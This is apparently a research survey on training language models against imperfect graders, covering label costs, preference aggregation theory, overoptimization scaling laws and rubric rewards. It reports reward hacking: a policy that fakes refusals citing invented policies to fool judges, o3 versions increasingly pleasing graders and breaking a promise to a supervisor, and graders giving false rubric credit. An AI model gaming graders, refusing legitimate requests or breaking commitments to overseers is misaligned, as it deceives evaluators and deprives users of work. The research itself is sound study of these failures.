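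Large runs may need fewer expert labels per rollout than these experiments did. Labels go stale because the policy changes, and a run with large batches produces many more rollouts for each change. Asghari and colleagues also expect their method's advantage to grow with the number of labels. However, both studies used small policies and short outputs, and a grader may need more examples to learn to tell a sound 50-page report from one that only looks sound.

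### Results with human judges

Neither Asghari and colleagues nor Ye and Benton used live human experts. A model in the expert's role is consistent in the standard it applies, whereas human experts often disagree. At the 71% agreement rate in OpenAI's study, the smallest label budget for stories would have to be 2.4 times as large, or 18,000 labels, which would cost about $1.5 million. Opus may also have been unusually easy for Haiku to imitate, since Anthropic trained both.

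Christiano and colleagues compared real and simulated raters on the same tasks. In the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. On Atari, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Human labels were probably less useful because contractors made mistakes, differed from one another, and submitted labels in bursts. In one robotics task, human labels worked better than simulated ones because the instructions told contractors to prefer a robot that stood upright, which turned out to help training. Needing up to twice as many labels would not overturn the newer results, but this comparison used contractors judging two-second clips.

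*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a dataset for training language models, made up of preferences from pools of human specialists across several kinds of task. Reward models trained on it set records on a standard benchmark, and the best were then used as graders in reinforcement learning. The dataset's creators knew of no evidence on how well a model acting as a specialist matches a real one.

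The most complete example with human experts comes from mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score proofs written by a model: 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The researchers trained a grader to write an analysis of each proof and predict the mathematicians' score. The grader's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ was its predicted score and s was the mathematicians' score.

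As in the story task, scores alone were not enough to teach the grader sound reasons. The grader could give a bad proof the right score while inventing errors. The mathematicians therefore also scored a sample of the grader's analyses, and a second grader learned from those scores to check whether the reported errors were real. With this check in the reward, the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the second grader, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first grader's scores for proofs were as accurate as before.

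The grader then supplied the rewards for a model that wrote proofs. As that model improved, its errors became harder to find, and the grader needed new labels. At first, people labeled proofs by reviewing several analyses of each one produced by the grader. Checking whether a reported error is real takes less work than finding it, so experts could label more proofs in the same time. For the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues automated this step. The grader analyzed each proof many times, other checks confirmed or rejected the errors it reported, and a proof with no confirmed error counted as correct. In spot checks, these automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment.

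Human mathematicians judged the trained model's final results. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. So a model trained on a learned grader's rewards also did well by the standards of the experts the grader had learned to imitate.

Proofs suit this method better than most expert work does. Mathematicians can nearly always agree on whether a reported gap in a proof is real, so using more compute to search for gaps makes the labels more reliable. But when one reader objects that a story's ending is sentimental, or that a memo gives too much weight to one precedent, other qualified readers may defend the author's choice, and running the grader another 64 times would not settle the disagreement.

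## Theory of what is lost when judgment becomes a score

A lawyer compares two memos on whether a client can end a supply contract. One is easier to read but overlooks a clause requiring 90 days' notice, so she prefers the other. If a developer trains a reward model on her choice, her judgment goes through four reductions before it affects the policy. Her reasons become a verdict, and the developer then pools it with other lawyers' verdicts, fits a function to these labels, and uses the function to score memos that no lawyer has read. Each reduction can lose part of her judgment. Some of the losses come from replacing the expert with a model, and others would occur even if a lawyer graded every rollout.

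### From reasons to a verdict

The lawyer's choice does not record that the notice clause decided the matter, or whether the decision was close. Even a record of how long she took would help. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that response times can carry information about how strong a preference is that the choice alone does not.

If she graded every rollout, her reasons would still be lost, because the update uses only numbers, but the loss would do less harm. She would mark down every memo that overlooked the clause, and over many rollouts the policy would learn to mention it. A reward model trained on her verdicts has to infer from examples why the memo lost, and it may learn to penalize clear writing instead of the omission. This may partly explain why the policy exploited Ye and Benton's score-only grader so quickly.

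A verdict also leaves out whatever the expert could not know at the time. The memo's real test comes months later, if the supplier sues. *RLHS* (2025) describes how feedback given before the outcome is known can reward deception, because the evaluator has to predict the outcome and the policy's answer can influence that prediction. It proposes simulating the outcome and collecting the judgment afterward. A lawyer who graded every rollout on the day it was written would have the same problem, and so would a prompted judge.

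### From many raters to one set of labels

Suppose that 60% of raters value output A at 1 and output B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Output A could be a short memo that saves most readers a few minutes, and B a longer one with a warning that some clients badly need. The average value is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. If every rater always chooses the output they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit scores A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training moves the policy toward A.

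Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". In the example, the hidden context is the rater's group, but it could also be the rater's mood or instructions. They prove that a reward model fitted to judgments with hidden context ranks outputs by Borda count, a score from an old voting rule. This is the probability that an output wins a comparison, averaged over the other outputs.

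Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that an output with a higher actual win rate than another must also have a higher score. The fitting error is lowest when each output's average predicted win rate equals its average win rate in the data, and raising an output's score always raises its predicted win rate. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random, and a function that can give every output its own score.

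With two outputs, the Borda count follows the majority. With more, the ranking can depend on which outputs are in the pool. Suppose the pool also contains B′, a copy of B with a typing error, and everyone slightly prefers B to B′. A still wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against B′, an average of 70%, so it now ranks first, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. This can easily happen in practice because language models often produce many near-copies of one answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to outputs that are similar to many others, but the developer has to decide how to measure similarity.

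In the enlarged pool, the reward model ranks B above A, although 60% prefer A to B. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, which discards both the size of the minority and the strength of its views.

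Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking fitted to pooled judgments still matches the ranking by average value if individual raters' departures from the average follow the same distribution for every output and are independent between outputs. Ordinary random error meets both conditions, but the example fails the first because opinions differ far more about B than about A.

A better fitting method cannot solve the problem in general. If the 40% valued B at 0.1 instead of 10, they would make the same choices, but B's average value would be 0.04 and A should win. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm that sees only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value. Numerical ratings would recover it if all raters used the scale in the same way, but they would give the most influence to people with the most extreme views or those willing to exaggerate.

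### What noisy choices reveal

The example assumes that each rater always picks the option they value more. If each rater instead chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to their own values, the 60% pick A only 73% of the time because they prefer it slightly, while the 40% pick B almost every time. A then wins 44% of the comparisons and B ranks first, because how consistently raters choose reflects how much they care.

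In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how much this helps in the worst case. They scale each person's values to lie between 0 and 1 and use a parameter, here called k, for how reliably people choose what they value more. At k = 10, their model reproduces the noisy version of the example. They divide the best achievable average value by the average value that a training method achieves. If each person makes one comparison, every method has cases in which this ratio is at least about k/2. At k = 10, some populations would therefore get at most about a fifth of the average value they could have had.

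For standard RLHF, Gölz and colleagues found that the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with k when training must keep the policy close to its starting model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the outputs people compared and the outputs of the starting model. When the two match and the method clips extreme rewards, the worst-case ratio grows only in proportion to k, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. A developer can therefore avoid most of this loss by having raters compare the starting model's own outputs.

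### Pooling when people grade every rollout

Having people grade every rollout might not avoid the pooling problem. If they choose between pairs, an output's average reward is its win rate, so the policy again favors outputs with high Borda counts. If they give scores, the result depends on the update rule. Suppose each group of outputs is half A and half B, and one rater scores the whole group. A rater from the 60% gives A an advantage of +0.5 over the group's average, and a rater from the 40% gives it −5. The average over many groups is −1.7, so training favors B. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which turns these advantages into +1 and −1. Their average is +0.2, so training favors A, because the division removes the strength of each rater's preference, as a pairwise choice does.

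The Borda theorem applies to reward models fitted to comparisons, not directly to prompted judges. Whoever writes a judge's instructions has to decide how much a warning matters compared with brevity, so the pooling happens before grading starts. Halpern and colleagues make the same point about training a model on a written constitution, since people have to settle their disagreements about what goes into it.

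Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of pooling labels in a public dataset where some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful response. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response to a safe one on 3.7% of the jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for one trained on both sets of labels. They also trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response and ranked responses by the low end of the range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

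### From labels to a fitted function

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda result requires an unrestricted reward function. A real reward model computes every score with the same weights, so a change that corrects one score also shifts others.

Suppose a reward model's only input is the length of a memo. Every lawyer prefers a ten-page memo to a two-page or one-page memo, because only the ten-page memo covers all the issues. Every lawyer also prefers the one-page memo to the two-page memo, which adds only padding. The best fit is a score that rises with length, since this gets two of the three comparisons right by a wide margin. But it also ranks the two-page memo above the one-page memo, even though every lawyer prefers the shorter one.

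Ge and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which Halpern and colleagues describe. When the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, a broad family of fitting methods, including Bradley–Terry, can produce a function that reverses a unanimous preference, even if the developer has every rater's complete preferences. Later work extended this to richer functions. The theorem establishes only that such cases exist. A large reward model can distinguish far more than length, so reversals should be rarer, but more labels of the same kind would not remove a reversal caused by the limits of the function itself.

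Scores can also misrepresent a group's preferences. Suppose one lawyer ranks three memos A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. An alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which trains the policy directly on pairwise preferences. The goal is a policy whose outputs are preferred at least half the time when compared with those of any other policy. In this example, that policy would produce each memo equally often.

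An expert who looked at every rollout would not be limited by a fitted function, but turning the three lawyers' majorities into scores would still lose the cycle. The theorem about unanimity does not cover a prompted judge that the developer has not fitted to labels, but such a judge can still miss what the experts noticed.

### Selecting on a noisy score

The last reduction comes when the fitted function scores outputs that no expert has judged. Training loses some of its benefit even when the grader is right on average, because high scores come partly from chance errors in the grading.

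Suppose the true quality of an output follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy reward adds independent noise of the same size. The proxy's standard deviation is √2, or 1.41. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the rollout with the highest proxy reward scores about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula for its expected true quality. When the means are zero, it is

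proxy score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

Half of the proxy's variance is noise, so the selected rollout has an expected quality of 1.25. With a perfect grader, it would be 1.77.

Noise of this size is realistic for human experts. Two graders with such errors would each pick the truly better output 75% of the time and would agree with each other on about 67% of pairs, close to the 71% agreement among the experts in OpenAI's GDPval study. This loss would therefore occur even if an expert graded every rollout.

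Independent normal noise makes selection less effective, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* points out that if this were the only kind of error, true reward would always rise with the proxy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. If they are rare enough and independent of quality, selecting for ever higher scores raises expected quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper bound. If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are more common, the highest scores can come mostly from errors, and a KL penalty does not solve the problem.

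### When training on the proxy raises the expert reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts the probability of every rollout instead of keeping only the best of 16. Ye and Benton derive a simple condition for when this helps. For one prompt, the average expert reward is

J = Σ π(y) R(y),

where π(y) is the probability of output y and R(y) is the expert reward. Suppose a small training step changes each output's probability in proportion to its proxy advantage A(y):

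change in π(y) ≈ η π(y) A(y),

where η is a small step size. Substituting this into J gives

change in J ≈ η Σ π(y) A(y) R(y) = η × the average of A(y) R(y).

Advantages average to zero, so the average product of the proxy advantage and the expert reward is their covariance. The expert reward rises if the two are positively correlated.

If four rollouts have proxy advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1 and expert rewards of 80, 40, 60 and 20, the average product of advantage and reward is (80 + 40 − 60 − 20)/4 = +10. The step therefore helps, even though the grader ranked the rollout worth 40 above the one worth 60. If the first rollout were a polished fake that the expert would score at 10, the average would be −7.5 and the step would do harm.

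The condition applies to any source of rewards, including prompted judges and people. If the expert's own scores are the rewards, the condition holds unless all the scores are equal, and independent random errors do not change the expected direction.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) likewise finds that, with pass-or-fail rewards, training reduces the share of bad outputs if the grader passes good work more often than bad work, and increases it if the opposite is true. An expert who is wrong 18% of the time therefore slows learning but does not reverse it. The analysis assumes that errors are independent and equally likely for all bad outputs. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) questions the assumption of independence. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested the prediction on real software tests that were too lenient and found that, as predicted, training did not increase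 the share of wrong solutions that passed. But close to half of the undeserved reward went to code with real bugs. These cases were concentrated on certain tasks, a pattern the average had hidden.

### Where the condition fails

The derivation assumes that each output's probability can change independently. In a real model, all outputs depend on the same weights, so reinforcing one memo also changes the probability of memos that the grader has not scored.

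An average over prompts can also be misleading. Ye and Benton average the correlations for each prompt, which ignores how much the expert reward varies between a prompt's outputs. Suppose the correlation is +0.5 on nine prompts where expert rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and −0.5 on a tenth where the standard deviation is 20. The average correlation is +0.4. But GRPO scales advantages to the same size on every prompt, so the average effect on the expert reward is proportional to (9 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 20)/10 = −0.55, and training makes the outputs worse overall.

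The condition also applies to only one small step. Training changes which outputs the policy produces, so the correlation has to hold for the new outputs too. Ye and Benton found that the correlation declined during training. In later rounds with a prompted grader, the expert reward sometimes fell even though the measured correlation was positive. Measuring the correlation properly took on the order of 1,000 expert judgments. These would cost about $86,000 at the estimated price of a first professional review, so a developer could not afford to check the correlation at every step.

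### Low test error without low regret

Developers usually test a reward model on labeled outputs held out from fitting. But training should be judged by its regret, which is how far the trained policy's expert reward falls short of the best achievable. Fluri and colleagues have studied why a low test error does not guarantee low regret. The basic reason is that the test averages error over outputs the policy produces now, whereas training shifts the policy toward outputs the reward model scores highest.

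Suppose a grader correctly scores half of a policy's memos at 4 and almost all the rest at 6. The remaining one in a thousand relies on an invented precedent, and the grader gives it a 10 where the expert would give it a 0. The grader's average error is 0.01 points, it misorders only about 0.2% of random pairs, and its scores correlate with the expert's at 0.95.

The table applies the formula behind DPO, which gives the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength β, to this example.

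| KL penalty | Invented precedents | Average proxy reward | Average expert reward | Correlation of proxy and expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 5.01 | 5.00 | 0.95 |
| β = 2 | 1.1% | 5.51 | 5.40 | 0.49 |
| β = 1 | 8.8% | 6.13 | 5.26 | −0.67 |
| β = 0.5 | 85% | 9.41 | 0.87 | −0.99 |

As the penalty weakens and the grader stays the same, the expert reward rises a little and then collapses, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

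A policy is more likely to come across such errors in a large run. If one memo in 10,000 had the flaw, a set of 3,000 labeled memos would have a 74% chance of containing no flawed memos. A single training step with 25,088 rollouts, as in Xiaomi's runs, would contain two or three on average. The grader would score them far above the rest of their groups, and the policy would start to produce more of them.

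*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in similar terms. The proxy correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior, but optimizing it leaves the true reward lower than at the start. In one of the paper's simulations, the proxy for good traffic flow is average speed, which normally goes with short journey times. The trained policy raises average speed by blocking the on-ramps with the cars it controls, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars behind them wait indefinitely.

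They also prove a limit on the damage. Let r be the correlation under the starting policy. With gains measured in standard deviations of the respective reward under that policy,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

Here χ² measures how far the trained policy's behavior has moved from the starting policy's. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when a rare output becomes common. The theorem assumes that the trained policy does only things the starting policy had some chance of doing. In the memo example, it guarantees a gain of at least 0.35 points at β = 2, where the actual gain is 0.41. At β = 0.5 it allows a loss of up to 4.2 points, and the actual loss is 4.1. The theorem therefore supports keeping the policy close to its starting point, and Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing χ² instead of the KL divergence. The bound gives no assurance once the policy has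 moved far away, as it must to learn something very different.

The bound depends only on the correlation and on how far the policy moves, so it applies to prompted judges and human graders as well as reward models. An expert who read every memo would not have to extrapolate from old labels and might catch the invented precedent. But if the expert also missed it, the arithmetic in the table would be the same.

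### Accurate graders that teach slowly

A grader can also rank every output correctly and still be a poor source of rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training is slow when a grader gives nearly the same score to all the outputs the policy is likely to produce. This follows from Ye and Benton's condition, where the covariance equals the correlation between the proxy and expert rewards multiplied by the standard deviation of each. If the proxy's scores hardly differ, the covariance is small even when the correlation is perfect.

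Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance of the scores. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this bound tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate grader can take arbitrarily longer than training with one that ranks almost every pair of outputs wrongly but gives a very high score to one good output. Both proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps. The second also assumes that the policy has a separate parameter for every output, which no language model has.

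They therefore tested the idea on real models, with a strong reward model standing in for human preferences. One grader ranked outputs perfectly, but its scores had a variance of only 0.11. Another ranked only 66% of pairs from the policy correctly, but its scores had a variance of 0.63. Training with the less accurate grader raised the true reward much faster. For the first couple of passes through the data, it even worked better than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the true reward stopped rising sooner under graders like this one and sometimes fell.

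The compressed scores would not have hurt the selection of the best of 16 rollouts, because that depends only on how the rollouts are ranked. Razin and colleagues also prove that the best grader for one policy can be a poor grader for another, since it may give clearly different scores to the first policy's outputs but similar scores to the second's. An accuracy benchmark that ignores the policy therefore cannot show which grader will train that policy fastest.

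Their analysis does not depend on where the rewards come from, so it covers prompted judges and human experts too. When scores are nearly equal, GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges the noise as well as the signal. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results with a reward model's noisy scores but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

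The effect could be large with an expert's scores. When Claude Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly for Ye and Benton, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. If the true quality of the stories in a group and the grading noise both have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, noise makes up half of the variance in the scores, as in the best-of-16 example. If training makes the stories more alike, so that the standard deviation of their quality falls to 1.5 points, noise makes up 90% of the variance. Every story would then need nine independent gradings, averaged together, to bring the noise back down to half. An expert who graded every rollout with similar noise would likewise need more time per rollout as the policy improved.

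## Experiments on training against an imperfect grader

In theory, the expert reward can fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. Experiments have measured when this happens and how much of the gain is lost. Nearly all of them use a strong model instead of an expert, and they share a design.

1. The researchers pick a strong model and treat its verdicts as correct. This model is the true judge, and its score stands for the expert reward.
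2. The true judge labels a limited number of outputs.
3. A weaker model learns from the labels and becomes the grader.
4. The policy trains on the grader's scores alone.
5. At regular intervals, both models score the policy's current outputs, and the researchers compare the two curves.

Ye and Benton's test of a score-only grader used this design. A model can score many thousands of outputs cheaply, so researchers can repeat the experiment with different graders and different numbers of labels.

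### Two curves fitted in 2022

Most later work follows OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The paper used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true judge. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the response it scored higher. The team trained graders of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these labels and kept the other 10,000 for testing. The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters.

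The team optimized against the graders by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, in which the policy stays as it is and the grader picks the highest-scoring of its n responses. The team measured how far each method had moved from the starting policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Picking the best of 16 gives d = 1.35, and picking the best of 1,000 gives d = 2.43.

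If R is the gain in the true judge's score, the curves that fitted the data were

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the grader. A larger a means faster improvement at the start, and a larger b means the grader's errors outweigh the improvement sooner.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

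d = exp(a/b − 1),

where the gain is b exp(a/b − 1). Beyond the peak, further optimization destroys what the policy has gained. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

The team worked out the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the true score well when tested up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the starting policy, because its slope is infinite there. Distances from the starting policy are not comparable between the methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further for the same gain.

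Larger graders had a smaller b. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every grader size, so the benefit of a larger grader came entirely from its smaller b. The peak true score depends exponentially on b, so a small reduction in b can raise it considerably. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, the true score peaks at a KL divergence of 20, with a gain of 1.8. If a better grader lowers b to 0.35, the peak moves to a divergence of 41 and the gain rises to 2.2.

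The number of labels also mattered, though the team found no simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, graders of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more labels raised the true score and narrowed the gap between the curves. At $86 per expert judgment, reaching 2,000 comparisons would cost $172,000.

A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance. The larger policy therefore did not exploit the grader sooner.

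Training without a separate reward model does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve used for reinforcement learning to DPO and similar methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true score.

### How much more labels help

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing formula for labels. They start from the observation that M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses. The labels contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those covered. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of many draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. They prove that the true gain is at most

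σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A developer who lets the policy move further than the labels justify gains nothing and risks overoptimization.

The test of the formula used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest grader, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak true score, compared with 57% for a curve based on M itself.

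Increasing the number of labels from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. At $86 per label, the cost would rise from about $52,000 to $25.8 million. For the smallest grader, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, but that curve also implies steeply diminishing returns.

All the labels came from the starting policy's responses, which Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted instead of training a policy. Asghari and colleagues and Ye and Benton made their largest savings by collecting labels as the policy changed, which the theorem does not cover.

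*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also predicts the effect of fresh labels. If a developer divides training into k rounds and retrains the grader on fresh labels before each one, the true gain at distance d increases by b d log k, provided a and b stay constant. The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high, so each round contributes equally.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four such rounds with a 7-billion-parameter true judge, a 410-million-parameter policy and even smaller graders. Overoptimization decreased over the rounds, but a little remained after the fourth, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third, so fresh labels helped less than the formula predicts. Training each new grader on the labels from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest labels or a sample. Starting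 each round from the original policy was reliable, while policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

### Judges that reason before scoring

The graders in these experiments output a score immediately. A newer kind of grader writes out its reasoning first. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the true judge. The judge scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained graders of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on the results. Some graders learned only to predict the score. The reasoning graders first learned to imitate the judge's written reasoning as well, and were then trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate scores. Three small policies then trained against these graders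 for up to 1,200 steps.

Every policy trained on a non-reasoning grader eventually exploited it. Most earned the maximum score of 9 from their grader while their score from the true judge fell. With a larger grader, the true judge's score peaked higher and fell later, but even a 14-billion-parameter grader did not prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

With the reasoning graders, the two scores rose together. The true judge's score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. This pattern would usually be taken to mean that the problem was solved.

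Liu and colleagues then read the outputs. In one example, a user had asked for at least 350 words on which personal habits to change in order to succeed. The model trained from Llama-3.1-8B refused, claiming that a platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a marker suggesting that its response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. It used this strategy consistently across the 100 outputs the team inspected. The judging instructions already contained rules against manipulation, and adding more did not help.

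The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's output to that of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put a small model above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The benchmark used different prompts from training and compared outputs instead of scoring them. The policy still did well, even though it gave the user in the example no essay. The policies trained from the other two models did not do as well on the benchmark.

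An agreement test would not have predicted which graders the policies would exploit in the ordinary way. The table gives each grader's agreement with the true judge as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance, but it also accounts for how far apart the scores are.

| Grader | Agreement with the true judge | True judge's score during training |
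|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| 4 billion, reasoning imitated from the true judge | 85.9 | Rose, through fake refusals |
| 8 billion, reasoning imitated from the true judge | 89.3 | Rose |

Training against the 4-billion-parameter grader produced much higher true scores than training against the 14-billion-parameter one, even though the smaller grader agreed with the true judge slightly less. This is probably because the smaller grader had learned how the true judge reaches a verdict, including its mistakes, so a policy that found a weakness in the grader had also found one in the true judge.

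Because the graders reasoned, they needed as many chips as the policy training itself, whereas Xiaomi spent about an eighth of its budget on grading. Graders with shorter reasoning needed less compute, but agreement fell from 89.3 with about 980 tokens of reasoning to 79.9 with about 43, and the policies exploited them more.

### Policies that track what the grader rewards

A policy can exploit a grader without representing it, because training reinforces whatever scored well. But a policy that has learned to consider what its grader rewards could exploit a new grader as soon as it had learned what that grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this second tendency in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

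Researchers changed what the models believed about their graders. For each belief, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos, written as if the belief were true. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader favored double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership favored single ones, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then wrote code. If each copy used the quotation marks that the grader favored in its documents, the model was following the grader's preference over leadership's.

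The experiments needed two conflicting authorities because, in early tests with only one, models inferred that users must want whatever the grader rewarded. Following the grader then looked the same as serving the user.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and weak or mixed on the other two. The models' choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

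In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found that it could not finish the task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time when they had taught it the reverse. An early version broke the promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late version had already broken the promise close to 87% of the time before it had seen any documents, so the large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty.

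Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of tasks they tested, mainly coding. Still, the finding matters for the choice between expert and learned graders, because the tendency does not depend on the grader being a model. A policy trained on expert scores could also learn to please whoever is scoring, and even a perfect grader would give it no reason to stop. The difference between pleasing the grader and doing what the developer intended would appear only when the policy believed that nobody was grading, or that the grader wanted something else.

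### Graders with written criteria

Many developers now give the grader a list of criteria for each prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) tested how well such lists hold up as a training reward. A 7-billion-parameter policy answered medical and scientific questions, and a grader marked each criterion as met or not. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, which Liu and colleagues had used as their true judge. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

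Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the apparent new progress was false by the end. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

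The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly identical proportions, though the weak grader made about seven times as many. About 36% of the false credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% to answers in which the grader read something that was not there, and 29% to answers that were merely close to the point.

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested whether meeting more criteria made answers better, by comparing the medical policy trained on the strong grader with the untrained model. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

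The makeup of the lists may be one cause, since about 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalized faults, which are harder to foresee. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a similar trade-off within the criteria, with some aspects of quality falling steadily as the total score rose.

Judges without criteria do not always detect the damage. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a blind judge preferred the trained policy's answers to research questions in 262 of 300 pairs, although it was instructed to consider unnecessary length. At most 1% of the answers it preferred passed a separate check for redundancy, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers.

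Training on criteria can also produce small but real gains. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a system that searches documents and writes answers from them. Its reward combined search quality with criteria drawn from experts. Two judge models from other model families, neither of which was shown the criteria, ranked every policy trained this way above those trained on search quality alone. The improvement was about 0.01 on one judge's scale from 0 to 1.

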